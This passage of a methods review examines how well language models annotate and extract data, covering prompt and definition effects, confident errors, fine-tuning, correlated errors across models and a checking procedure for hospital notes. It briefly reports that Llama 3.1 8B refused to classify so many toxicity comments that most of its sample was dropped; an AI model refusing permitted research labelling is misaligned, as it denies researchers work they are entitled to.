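The gains on toxicity may have been modest because the researchers wrote poor prompts. To test this, they used DSPy, a program that searches for worked examples that maximise accuracy on a set of labelled texts. They gave it 100 labelled comments for each dataset and ran it separately for each model.

Average accuracy with the optimised examples was 80.2%, almost the same as with the bare prompt. Adding the definition raised it to 81.5%, slightly below the result with the definition alone. The effect of optimisation varied widely between models. It raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 81.6% to 84.4% but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 76.7% to 72.3%, so the gap between them grew from about 5 points to 12. Optimising a prompt for each model separately can therefore make models perform less alike.

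DSPy chose examples but didn't rewrite the definitions, so a different optimiser might have found a better prompt. It also had only 100 labelled comments to learn from, so it may have chosen examples that suited those comments but few others.

### Errors that models are sure of

Casanova and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. A fuller prompt corrected 51.8% of the wrong answers given with confidence between 60 and 70, but only 20.8% of those given with confidence above 90.

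Repeated attempts didn't help much. For six of the models, the researchers took 100 errors per dataset and tried to correct them in three steps, showing the model its earlier answers each time:

| Step | All errors corrected so far | Errors with confidence above 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a few examples | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Add the definition | 16.3% | 7.1% |
| Ask the model to reconsider | 18.7% | 8.5% |

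These rates are lower than for a single fuller prompt, perhaps because seeing its earlier answers made a model more likely to repeat them.

Some of these confident errors may be errors in the reference labels. If a person mislabelled a comment, a model that confidently gives the correct answer will be marked wrong, and a good prompt shouldn't change that answer. When the test was repeated on a forum dataset designed to reduce one known bias in such labels, no model's rescue rate exceeded 38.2%. This bias is therefore an unlikely explanation, but ordinary labelling mistakes are still possible.

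### An illustration in log-odds

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why the same instruction can correct one answer, leave another unchanged and spoil a third. Suppose that adding the sentence "Answer 'no' only if the note states it" to a prompt moves the log-odds by 1 towards not_documented on every note.

| What the note contains | Right value | Probability of "no" before | Probability of "no" after | Result |
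|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on smoking | not_documented | 0.60 | 0.36 | corrected |
| Nothing on smoking, but a pattern the model links to non-smokers | not_documented | 0.95 | 0.87 | still wrong |
| "Tobacco: neg." | no | 0.60 | 0.36 | spoiled |
| "Has never smoked" | no | 0.98 | 0.95 | still right |

As with preference training, a shift of this size changes the answer only where the model was close to undecided. Changing the answer in the second row would take a shift of nearly 3.

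Research on how models learn from examples in a prompt supports the general idea. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats examples as evidence that adds to a prior in log-odds, with each example adding less than the one before. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) gives a similar account of an artificial task, in which the prior determines how much context the model needs before its behaviour changes. If one example shifted the log-odds by 1 and the total grew with the square root of the number of examples, the second row would need nine examples instead of three.

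Real instructions don't shift every answer equally. A good rule moves the wrong answers more than the right ones. Here, a line explaining that "neg." means an explicit "no" would do that. Casanova's models also reported their confidence in words, which may not match the probabilities they assigned to the labels.

### A paraphrase is different from a new definition

Casanova and colleagues conclude that the choice of definition matters more than the choice of model. This seems to contradict Murin, who found that changing the model had much more effect than rewording the prompt. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025), which is about judging whether search results are relevant, also found that slight rewording made no noticeable difference and that the model mattered more.

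The results are compatible because the researchers changed different things. Murin's prompts all expressed the same schema, so a perfect reader would have given the same answers to all of them. Casanova's definitions put the boundary of "toxic" in different places, so a perfect reader would have changed some answers. For example, if a patient quit smoking in 2010, "Does the patient smoke?" and "Is the patient a smoker?" should both produce "no", but "Has the patient ever smoked?" should produce "yes".

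The size of Casanova's effect also depends heavily on one dataset. On Fox News comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6% with a broad definition from game chat to 78.4% with a narrow one from Twitter, a spread of 17 points. On the other four datasets the spread was 5.6 to 8.3 points, only slightly more than the roughly 5 points between models. All of these definitions were wrong for the dataset, so the figures show how much harm a bad definition can do. That harm may be larger than the gain from replacing an adequate definition with a good one.

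The models' stated confidence gave little indication of that harm. They labeled too few comments as toxic under narrow definitions and too many under broad ones, but their average stated confidence stayed between 85.0% and 90.6%, compared with 87.0% for the bare prompt.

Some apparent paraphrases of a prompt can change the annotations substantially. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), replacing words with synonyms moved the annotations by about 3 points, which could be due to chance. Restructuring the clauses moved them by 8 to 28 points, even though the researchers had tried to preserve the meaning. The arrangement of a task can also matter. Reiter and colleagues kept their definitions constant and still saw large shifts.

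Among instructions meant to improve a prompt, explicit rules seem to help most, but only slightly. Across the 64 prompts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, classification rules were associated with an increase of about 0.03 in agreement between models and people, compared with about 0.016 for standardised label wording and 0.013 for assigning the model a role.

### When the label outweighs its definition

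A definition has less influence when it conflicts with the usual meaning of its label. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, swapped definitions among the labels of three political datasets. For example, a prompt might attach the definition of a march to the label "rally", so a model that followed the prompt would label marches as rallies. The table gives the results for Mistral 7B with no worked examples in the prompt.

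| Dataset | Followed the swapped definition | Kept the original meaning | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests in US news | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% |
| Policies in party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |

A larger model had the same problem. In a smaller test on the protest reports, Llama 3.3 70B applied the swapped definition to 24.5% of texts and the original meaning to 57.0%.

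Worked examples had more influence than definitions. When the prompt included 8 to 20 similar texts with their original labels, Mistral hardly ever followed the swapped definitions (F1 of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1). When Mishra and colleagues relabelled the same examples to match the swapped definitions, F1 rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. Examples therefore need checking as carefully as rules, because an example left over from an earlier version of a schema may override the new instructions.

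No real schema would define a rally as a march, so the test exaggerates the conflict. But milder conflicts are common. For example, the lymphedema study used "surgery" to include vein procedures. A more specific field name, such as "vein procedure", might work better than a long definition of a familiar word.

Removing meaningful category names is not a reliable solution. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) reports that replacing the names with codes made a model worse at recognising the category "other" in the Pakistan data, and made little difference to the categories in a second dataset, on how politicians claim credit.

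### Four reasons an error survives

An error that persists after a prompt has been improved can have one of four causes, and each calls for a different response.

A model may lack the **knowledge or skill** a task needs. For example, it may not know that "wedging" of a vertebra can mean a fracture. A prompt can supply that fact, but only if the prompt's author knows that the model lacks it. Skills are harder to supply, as the next experiment shows.

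A prompt may not correct **a strong prior**. The model may interpret the definition correctly and still favour a word's usual meaning or a fact from its training. Earlier research reviewed in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found that models follow a supplied text more readily when their prior is weak. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), recent models usually adopted a document's answer over a conflicting one from training, but they resisted plainly false claims. GPT and Claude kept their answers from training most often. This resistance causes errors in extraction, which should record what a document states even if it is wrong.

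More detail about toxicity in the prompt doesn't help when a model's training has made it too cautious to give a label. In Casanova's three-step test, Llama 3.1 8B refused to classify so many comments that the researchers had to drop 78.8% of its sample. A team could try another model, or at least count refusals separately from errors.

**Some text is ambiguous.** Casanova's rescue rate also fell at the lowest levels of confidence. Many of the comments at those levels were single words from game chat, such as "noob" or "bot", which could be insults or jokes depending on the conversation. A prompt can set a rule for unclear cases, which may make models agree, but it can't reveal what the player meant.

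Tai and Li offer a way to tell some of these causes apart. For each common type of error, a researcher reads five to ten of the affected texts with the written rules and the reference labels. If the rules clearly support the reference, the model is wrong. If the rules are vague or contradictory, the researcher revises them. In the Pakistan data, for example, the rules counted any body with bullet wounds as an assassination, without requiring evidence that someone had targeted the victim. Adding that requirement and clarifying when to use "other" raised the F1 for "other" on new texts from 0.43 to 0.54 with Llama 3.3 70B, and also helped Gemma 4 31B.

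Other errors in the same dataset came from inconsistent reference labels. Nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different labels, so no prompt can make a model match both except by chance.

Written rules also leave out things that people learn in training. Tai and Li report that the original team behind the data on claiming credit reached an agreement of 0.78 (1 is perfect) after several rounds of training and discussion. Independent coders who, like a zero-shot model, had only the published rules reached about 0.43.

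### Recognising a relation and failing to extract it

A model can have the right concept and still extract badly. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, which found large gains from SFT, also tested where extraction fails. It gave models two accounts of the same events and asked for every pair of statements that conveyed the same information. One easier version supplied the relevant statements and asked the model only to match them. Another supplied a single pair and asked whether the two statements overlapped. The table gives F1.

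| Model | Judge a given pair | Match given statements | Extract from the full texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6 | 44.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 86.6 | 62.2 | 40.7 |
| Phi 4 14B | 89.3 | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.8 | 67.8 | 61.1 |

All four models were fairly good at judging whether a given pair overlapped, so a better definition of "overlap" would probably help little. Most of the loss came from finding the statements and matching them. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because guessing does much better on a yes/no question than on a search through two texts, but the gap is too large for guessing to explain all of it.

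Neither examples nor step-by-step reasoning helped consistently. Reasoning raised Qwen 3.6 35B's score on overlapping statements from 53.4 to 59.4 but lowered its score on statements found only in the second text from 74.5 to 49.1. Supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen 3 8B's score on overlapping statements from 40.7 to 60.0, and fine-tuning on a quarter of the training data raised it to 57.8.

This task requires comparing two texts, which is harder than filling in most forms. A similar problem could arise in a discharge summary that lists a drug on page 1 and changes its dose on page 4. The model may have learned that a later dose replaces an earlier one and still fail to connect the two passages. Splitting the work into two steps, first finding every mention of the drug and then deciding the dose, might help more than adding another rule.

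### Training three models on the same reports

Fine-tuning can bring models with very different zero-shot results close together. In *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked small models to record new fractures at eight levels of the neck and skull base from hospital CT reports. They trained the models on 1,064 reports from 2017 and tested them on 7,503 from the next five years, all labelled by specialists.

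The researchers compared two prompts and two kinds of training. The two-step prompt asked the model to summarise the relevant findings before filling in the form. Standard training used LoRA on the completed forms. The modified training also taught the model to write short fracture summaries, using those that best matched the specialists' labels. The scores are F1.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi 3.5 Mini | Gap between best and worst |
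|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 0.669 | 0.791 | 0.859 | 0.190 |
| Two-step prompt | 0.730 | 0.797 | 0.763 | 0.067 |
| Standard training | 0.885 | 0.890 | 0.877 | 0.013 |
| Modified training | 0.909 | 0.902 | 0.880 | 0.029 |

The two-step prompt also narrowed the gap, but partly by making Phi worse. The share of fractures that Phi found fell from 84.5% to 66.8%, apparently because its summaries left some out. Training narrowed the gap further and improved every model.

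Gemma's main zero-shot problem was that its threshold for reporting a fracture was too low. It found 93.2% of the fractures, but only 54.3% of the fractures it reported were real. After standard training, 88.3% of those it reported were real, and it still found 89.9% of the fractures. As in the French legal experiment, the model seems to have learned from the labels how much evidence a "yes" requires. A more detailed prompt might also have raised the threshold somewhat, since Hu and colleagues had refined their prompts mainly to prevent format errors and keep the models' behaviour stable.

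The models may return different records even when their scores are similar. After standard training, Gemma still reported more false fractures than Phi and missed fewer real ones. The study didn't measure agreement between models, and it used reports from a single hospital. The larger Gemma 3 27B reached 0.913 with the zero-shot prompt alone, so a high score didn't always require training.

Some errors remained after training. The researchers reviewed 30 reports in which the best version of Gemma 4B had missed a fracture. Thirteen described the fracture explicitly, so the model was at fault. In nine, the radiologist had used uncertain wording such as "possible" or "may represent". Most of the 23 false alarms came from old damage, disease or surgery that fell outside the definition of a new fracture. One came from a typing error in the report, which put a fracture at C2, in the neck, instead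 of T2, in the upper back.

Fine-tuning on labels can also make a model adapt less readily to new definitions. When Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the original political labels and then swapped the definitions, both kept the original meanings more often than without fine-tuning, by 5 to 29 points. They followed the new definitions more often in only one of six comparisons, by 2 points. A hospital that fine-tunes a model and later changes its definition of a fracture may therefore need to retrain the model, because editing the prompt might not be enough.

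### Where the prior comes from

Casanova and colleagues could not determine which stage of training shapes a model's concept of toxicity, or distinguish a lack of ability from the effects of deliberate safety training, because all nine of their models had already been post-trained. They write that doing so would require matched base and post-trained models. Hu and colleagues face a similar limit in explaining why Phi did so well without fine-tuning. A version of Phi with extra clinical training scored lower before fine-tuning, so medical text alone doesn't seem to be the reason, but the released models differ in too many ways to separate the effects of pretraining data from those of instruction tuning.

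## Does agreement between models mean the answer is right?

Agreement makes an answer more likely to be right, but less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. In the brain-imaging study, answers that all four models gave were right more often than answers on which they split. *Beyond Agreement* (2026) found a similar pattern with eight models extracting names and terms from biomedical text. Items that only one model extracted were correct 26.6% of the time, compared with 94.0% for items that all eight extracted. Accuracy rose most when a second model extracted the same item. But 90 of the 1,496 unanimous items were wrong.

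### What agreement would prove if errors were independent

Suppose two models each fill in a yes/no field correctly on 80% of notes. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of notes and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Because the field has only two possible values, the models also agree when both are wrong. They therefore agree on 68% of notes, and 64/68 = 94% of the agreed answers are right. If four such models agreed, they would be right 99.6% of the time.

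Errors that overlap weaken this evidence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are wrong together:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. ρ is 0 if the errors are independent, and 1 if the models are equally accurate and wrong on exactly the same notes. When both error rates are 0.2, the formula reduces to 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

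| Correlation of errors | Both right | Both wrong | Models agree | Share of agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 8% | 76% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 84% | 86% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 100% | 80% |

As the overlap grows, the models agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. In the last row, the second model adds no information. A team that sees two models agree on 84% of notes can't tell from that figure whether the models are accurate or just similar to each other.

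Agreement between two models is stronger evidence when a field has many possible values, because models that made random errors would rarely pick the same wrong value out of 47. But models' errors aren't random, so two models can agree on a wrong value more often than chance would predict.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Developers draw much of their pretraining text from the same public web, so their models probably learn many of the same associations, such as the one between furosemide and potassium chloride. Post-training can overlap too, since developers reuse public datasets and train models on other models' outputs. If several developers reward complete-looking answers, their models may all fill in the same field when the source text gives no value for it. These explanations are plausible, but no experiment seems to have measured how much shared extraction error comes from pretraining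 or post-training.

A shared prompt can lead models to make the same error even if they were trained differently. If the prompt defines "surgery" in a way the researchers didn't intend, every model that follows the definition will return the same wrong value. Models that follow instructions more closely will agree on that wrong value more often. Shared errors can also arise when a program converts the PDFs to text, because if it garbles a dose, all the models receive the same garbled text.

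### Measured overlap between vendors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models made the same mistakes in two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In the first, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In the second, which covered 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

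Models from the same company shared more errors, but the effect was small, at about 2 points in the first collection and 7 in the second. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) used a different measure of similarity and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Replacing two weak models with two strong ones should reduce errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to catch by comparing answers.

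Newer figures for shared errors are no lower. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) tested three models on questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% by chance. On 134 of the 1,500 questions, every usable answer was the same and contradicted the answer key. The key may be wrong on some of these questions, so some of the overlap may be models agreeing on the correct answer.

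Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which goes into a formula for the number of independent votes:

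effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With the same correlation, even a very large panel would be worth at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent models of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of the items they all agreed on. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best single model. Human raters disagreed on many of the items, but this kind of difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

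Choosing models from different families does not reliably reduce the errors they share. Gorbett's team tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's classification of a claim from its internal state. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across all pairs, this share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, mostly because some models were much more accurate than others. Accuracy is therefore probably a more important criterion than vendor when choosing a second model.

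A different kind of model may not help either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had ordinary language models and Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, grade texts against written criteria. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, when 50.3% would be expected if the errors were independent. On criteria with several levels, the models also agreed with each other more than with the human graders. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that unwritten grading conventions could cause this. The models had only the written criteria, so they could all miss the same convention.

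Agreement between repeated runs of one model is even weaker evidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. At least 80% of the answers matched on 77% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. In an exploratory comparison, two smaller Claude models also shared confident errors with GPT models more often than chance would explain.

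### Four models and 15,600 company filings

*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on extraction. Four open-weight models searched 15,600 annual reports from US companies for debt covenants with a numerical threshold, such as a promise to lenders to keep a leverage ratio below 4. Keyword rules first selected passages from each report, and all four models received the same passages and prompt. They agreed on about 89% of the reports.

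Two other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, then read 420 of the filings in full, including attached loan agreements. They confirmed the threshold in 138 of the 140 filings where all four extractors had found one, and found a threshold in 16 of the 220 where all four had found none. After weighting the sample to represent all filings and including 50 misses known from a separate check, Gun estimates that about 5% of the unanimous negatives were wrong, with a 95% interval from 2.5% to 9.2%. All four extractors missed the threshold in about one in eight of the filings that had one.

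Gun traced each of the 16 sampled misses to a rule that the four models shared.

| Why all four models missed the threshold | Filings |
|---|---|
| The prompt didn't ask for that kind of clause | 8 |
| The clause lay outside the selected passages | 5 |
| The threshold was a formula, which a later rule didn't count as a number | 2 |
| All four models extracted it, but a check on quotations rejected it | 1 |

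In the last case, the sentence ran across a page break. The models left the page number out of their quotations, so the program couldn't find the quoted words in the filing. A quotation check can therefore discard right answers.

Whether the eight clauses in the first row count as covenant thresholds depends on how broadly one defines the term. If only the plainest kind of covenant counts, the estimated error rate among unanimous negatives falls to about 1%.

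A short calculation shows why comparing models can't expose errors of this kind. Write a model's answer as the true value Y, plus an error c that all the models share, plus the model's own error e. For an amount such as a dose, the difference between models a and b is:

(Y + c + eₐ) − (Y + c + e_b) = eₐ − e_b

Agreement between models doesn't show that the answer is right, because comparing their answers can't reveal an error they share. If a PDF converter turns 80 mg into 30 mg, two models that make no mistakes of their own will both return 30 and agree on the wrong value.

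Gun showed this by changing one shared rule, whether to count thresholds in the attached loan agreements. Counting them raised the share of filings that each model flagged by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. The rule also affected the historical trend. Between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025, the share of filings with a threshold rose by about 13 points when the attachments were excluded, but by less than 8 when they were included. The models agreed about the trend under either rule.

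Training may still contribute to shared errors. The readers were language models too, so any mistake they shared with the extractors would have gone unnoticed, and Gun labelled only 40 clauses by hand as a check. All four models also shared a clear misjudgement in 56 filings, where they found a real threshold but tagged it as something other than debt, usually as a rule on bank capital, and a filter then discarded it. The prompt's list of bank-capital terms may have encouraged this mistake. Gun later added two models, and only one of them usually made the same mistake.

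### Using disagreement to find hard cases

Disagreement between models shows researchers what to check. *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026) used models to extract the reason police had stopped a driver from court judgments. Both the models and the human annotators disagreed on whether erratic driving meant a traffic violation or suspected intoxication. Comparing the models showed that the rule was unclear, but someone still had to read the judgments and decide whether the problem was the instructions or a model.

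The codebook study *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* turned this into a method for annotation, using 30 labels for what a tutor does in each message to a student. Its pilot found more variation between vendors than within one. Agreement (kappa) was between 0.68 and 0.90 when one model imitated different experts, and between 0.48 and 0.64 when different models imitated the same expert. The researchers then had six models from different vendors label 6,595 messages and selected cases on which the models disagreed.

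Two experts each spent about three hours labelling 60 of these messages and explaining their choices, without seeing the models' answers. A language model then used their explanations to rewrite the codebook, the written rules for each label. On 4,032 other messages, accuracy was 53.4% with the codebook from the start of the project, 57.8% with a version the experts had revised by hand over six months, and 64.9% with the version based on their explanations.

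Accuracy depended heavily on how the experts gave their input. It reached 60.5% when they answered general questions about the rules, but only 53.7% when they edited revisions that a language model had proposed. That was barely above the 53.1% reached when a model revised the rules with no expert input. The models could show where a boundary was unclear, but they couldn't predict which side of it the experts would choose.

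*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* doesn't show that three hours can replace six months, because the same two experts had already spent those months learning the task. It also didn't test explanations of randomly chosen messages, so part of the gain may come from the explanations rather than the focus on disagreement. A review of disagreements alone would not have found the Gun cases that every model missed.

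### When wrong labels lead to wrong findings

Researchers often use extracted values to compare groups, and a small error rate can produce a false result. In an invented example, 20% of patients smoke at each of two hospitals, and a model reads 1,000 notes from each. It finds every smoker at hospital A but misses a quarter of those at hospital B, where doctors use an unusual abbreviation. The model therefore reports rates of 20% and 15%. It is right on 97.5% of notes, but the difference between the hospitals is statistically significant on a standard test (p ≈ 0.003). A second model that fails to recognize the abbreviation would make the same errors, so agreement between the two would not reveal the problem.

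In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often labels from a model lead to a different conclusion than labels from humans. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 annotation tasks from published social science studies. They then used both model and human labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

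The conclusions were wrong about 31% of the time for the best models and 50% for the smallest. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o's results showed a difference in 26.3% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's results showed no difference in 31.7% of cases and the opposite difference in 4.3%. Its overall figure is (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2, or about 31%.

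All 18 models are now old, and current ones probably do better, since more accurate models led to fewer wrong conclusions. But on one task, some labels with an F1 of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Results near the usual threshold for statistical significance were the least reliable.

The researchers also looked for what predicted a wrong conclusion. Two features of the prompt, its level of detail and whether it included examples, accounted for about 0.1% of the variation that their analysis explained. Prompts may still matter, because the analysis explained only 15.4% of the total variation, and it counted label accuracy separately, although a good prompt would help mainly by improving accuracy. All the prompts were also reasonable, so the result is weak evidence about how much harm a bad definition would do.

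A researcher who tries many combinations of model and prompt can find almost any result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a significant one. Readers cannot check for this when a paper reports only one combination.

### Correcting the results with human labels

Human labels on a random sample can correct a bias in a model's labels. For a simple rate, the correction is:

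corrected rate = model's rate on all notes + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

At hospital B, the model labels 15% of patients as smokers. Suppose a person checks 100 random notes and finds five smokers that the model missed and no other errors. The corrected rate is 15% + 5% = 20%, and this correction removes the false difference between the hospitals.

But the correction is based on only 100 notes, so it has a 95% margin of error of about ±4.3 points. If hospital B really did have five points fewer smokers, the study could easily miss the difference. Correction therefore reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

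Baumann and colleagues tested two methods that extend this idea to statistical models. Design-based Supervised Learning removes bias by using each text's known chance of being selected for human labeling. Confidence-Driven Inference has people label more of the texts that the model is likely to get wrong, then adjusts for the uneven sampling. With as few as 100 human labels, the second method brought the false positive rate down to the intended 5%, while replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left it at 30% to 38%. But the corrections raised the false negative rate by up to 60 percentage points compared with replacing labels.

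Using the human labels alone often worked better. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall rate of wrong conclusions fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model. This approach suits someone who only wants to compare two groups, but not a hospital that needs a record for every patient. Statistical correction doesn't help the hospital either, because it adjusts the total without fixing individual records.

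### A procedure for a small team

The studies suggest the following procedure for a team extracting data from hospital notes. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Write down what each field should mean before writing any prompt. Gun recommends keeping this definition separate from the prompt's own categories, because eight of the 16 misses came from a gap between the two. The definition should also specify which documents count.

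2. Label a random sample of notes by hand. Two people should label them separately and then settle their differences. With 200 notes and a model that is right on 90% of them, the estimate of its accuracy has a margin of about ±4 points. Rare values need a larger sample. Use some of the notes to improve the prompt, and keep the rest for a final test. Another model is a poor substitute for these labels. In their study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues found that a model used as the reference made less accurate models look better than they were, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

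3. Run two or three models that do well on the sample, preferably from different vendors. Repeat some of the runs to see how much each model disagrees with itself.

4. Write several defensible prompts that express the same definitions, and run each one on every model. Choose them before looking at the results, and report what all of them produced. If a finding appears with only one prompt or one model, it is probably not safe to rely on.

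5. Give a selection of the disagreements to someone who knows the subject. That person should choose a value without seeing the models' answers and write a sentence explaining why. Use the explanations to revise the rules, then test the new prompt on notes that the models previously got right as well as on those they got wrong.

6. Check a random sample of unanimous answers, with separate samples for "yes", "no" and not_documented. The checker should read the whole original document, not the passages or converted text that the models saw. If one unanimous answer in 20 is wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Finding none is reassuring but doesn't prove that there are none. Gun's readers found no plain covenants in one group of 120 unanimous negatives, which was still compatible with an error rate of up to 3%.

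7. Record the exact version of each model, along with the date, settings, prompt and any software that prepared the text. Ding couldn't recover the model versions behind 265,000 answers and had to repeat part of the experiment with a known version. When a vendor retires a model, run its replacement on the labelled sample before using it on new notes.
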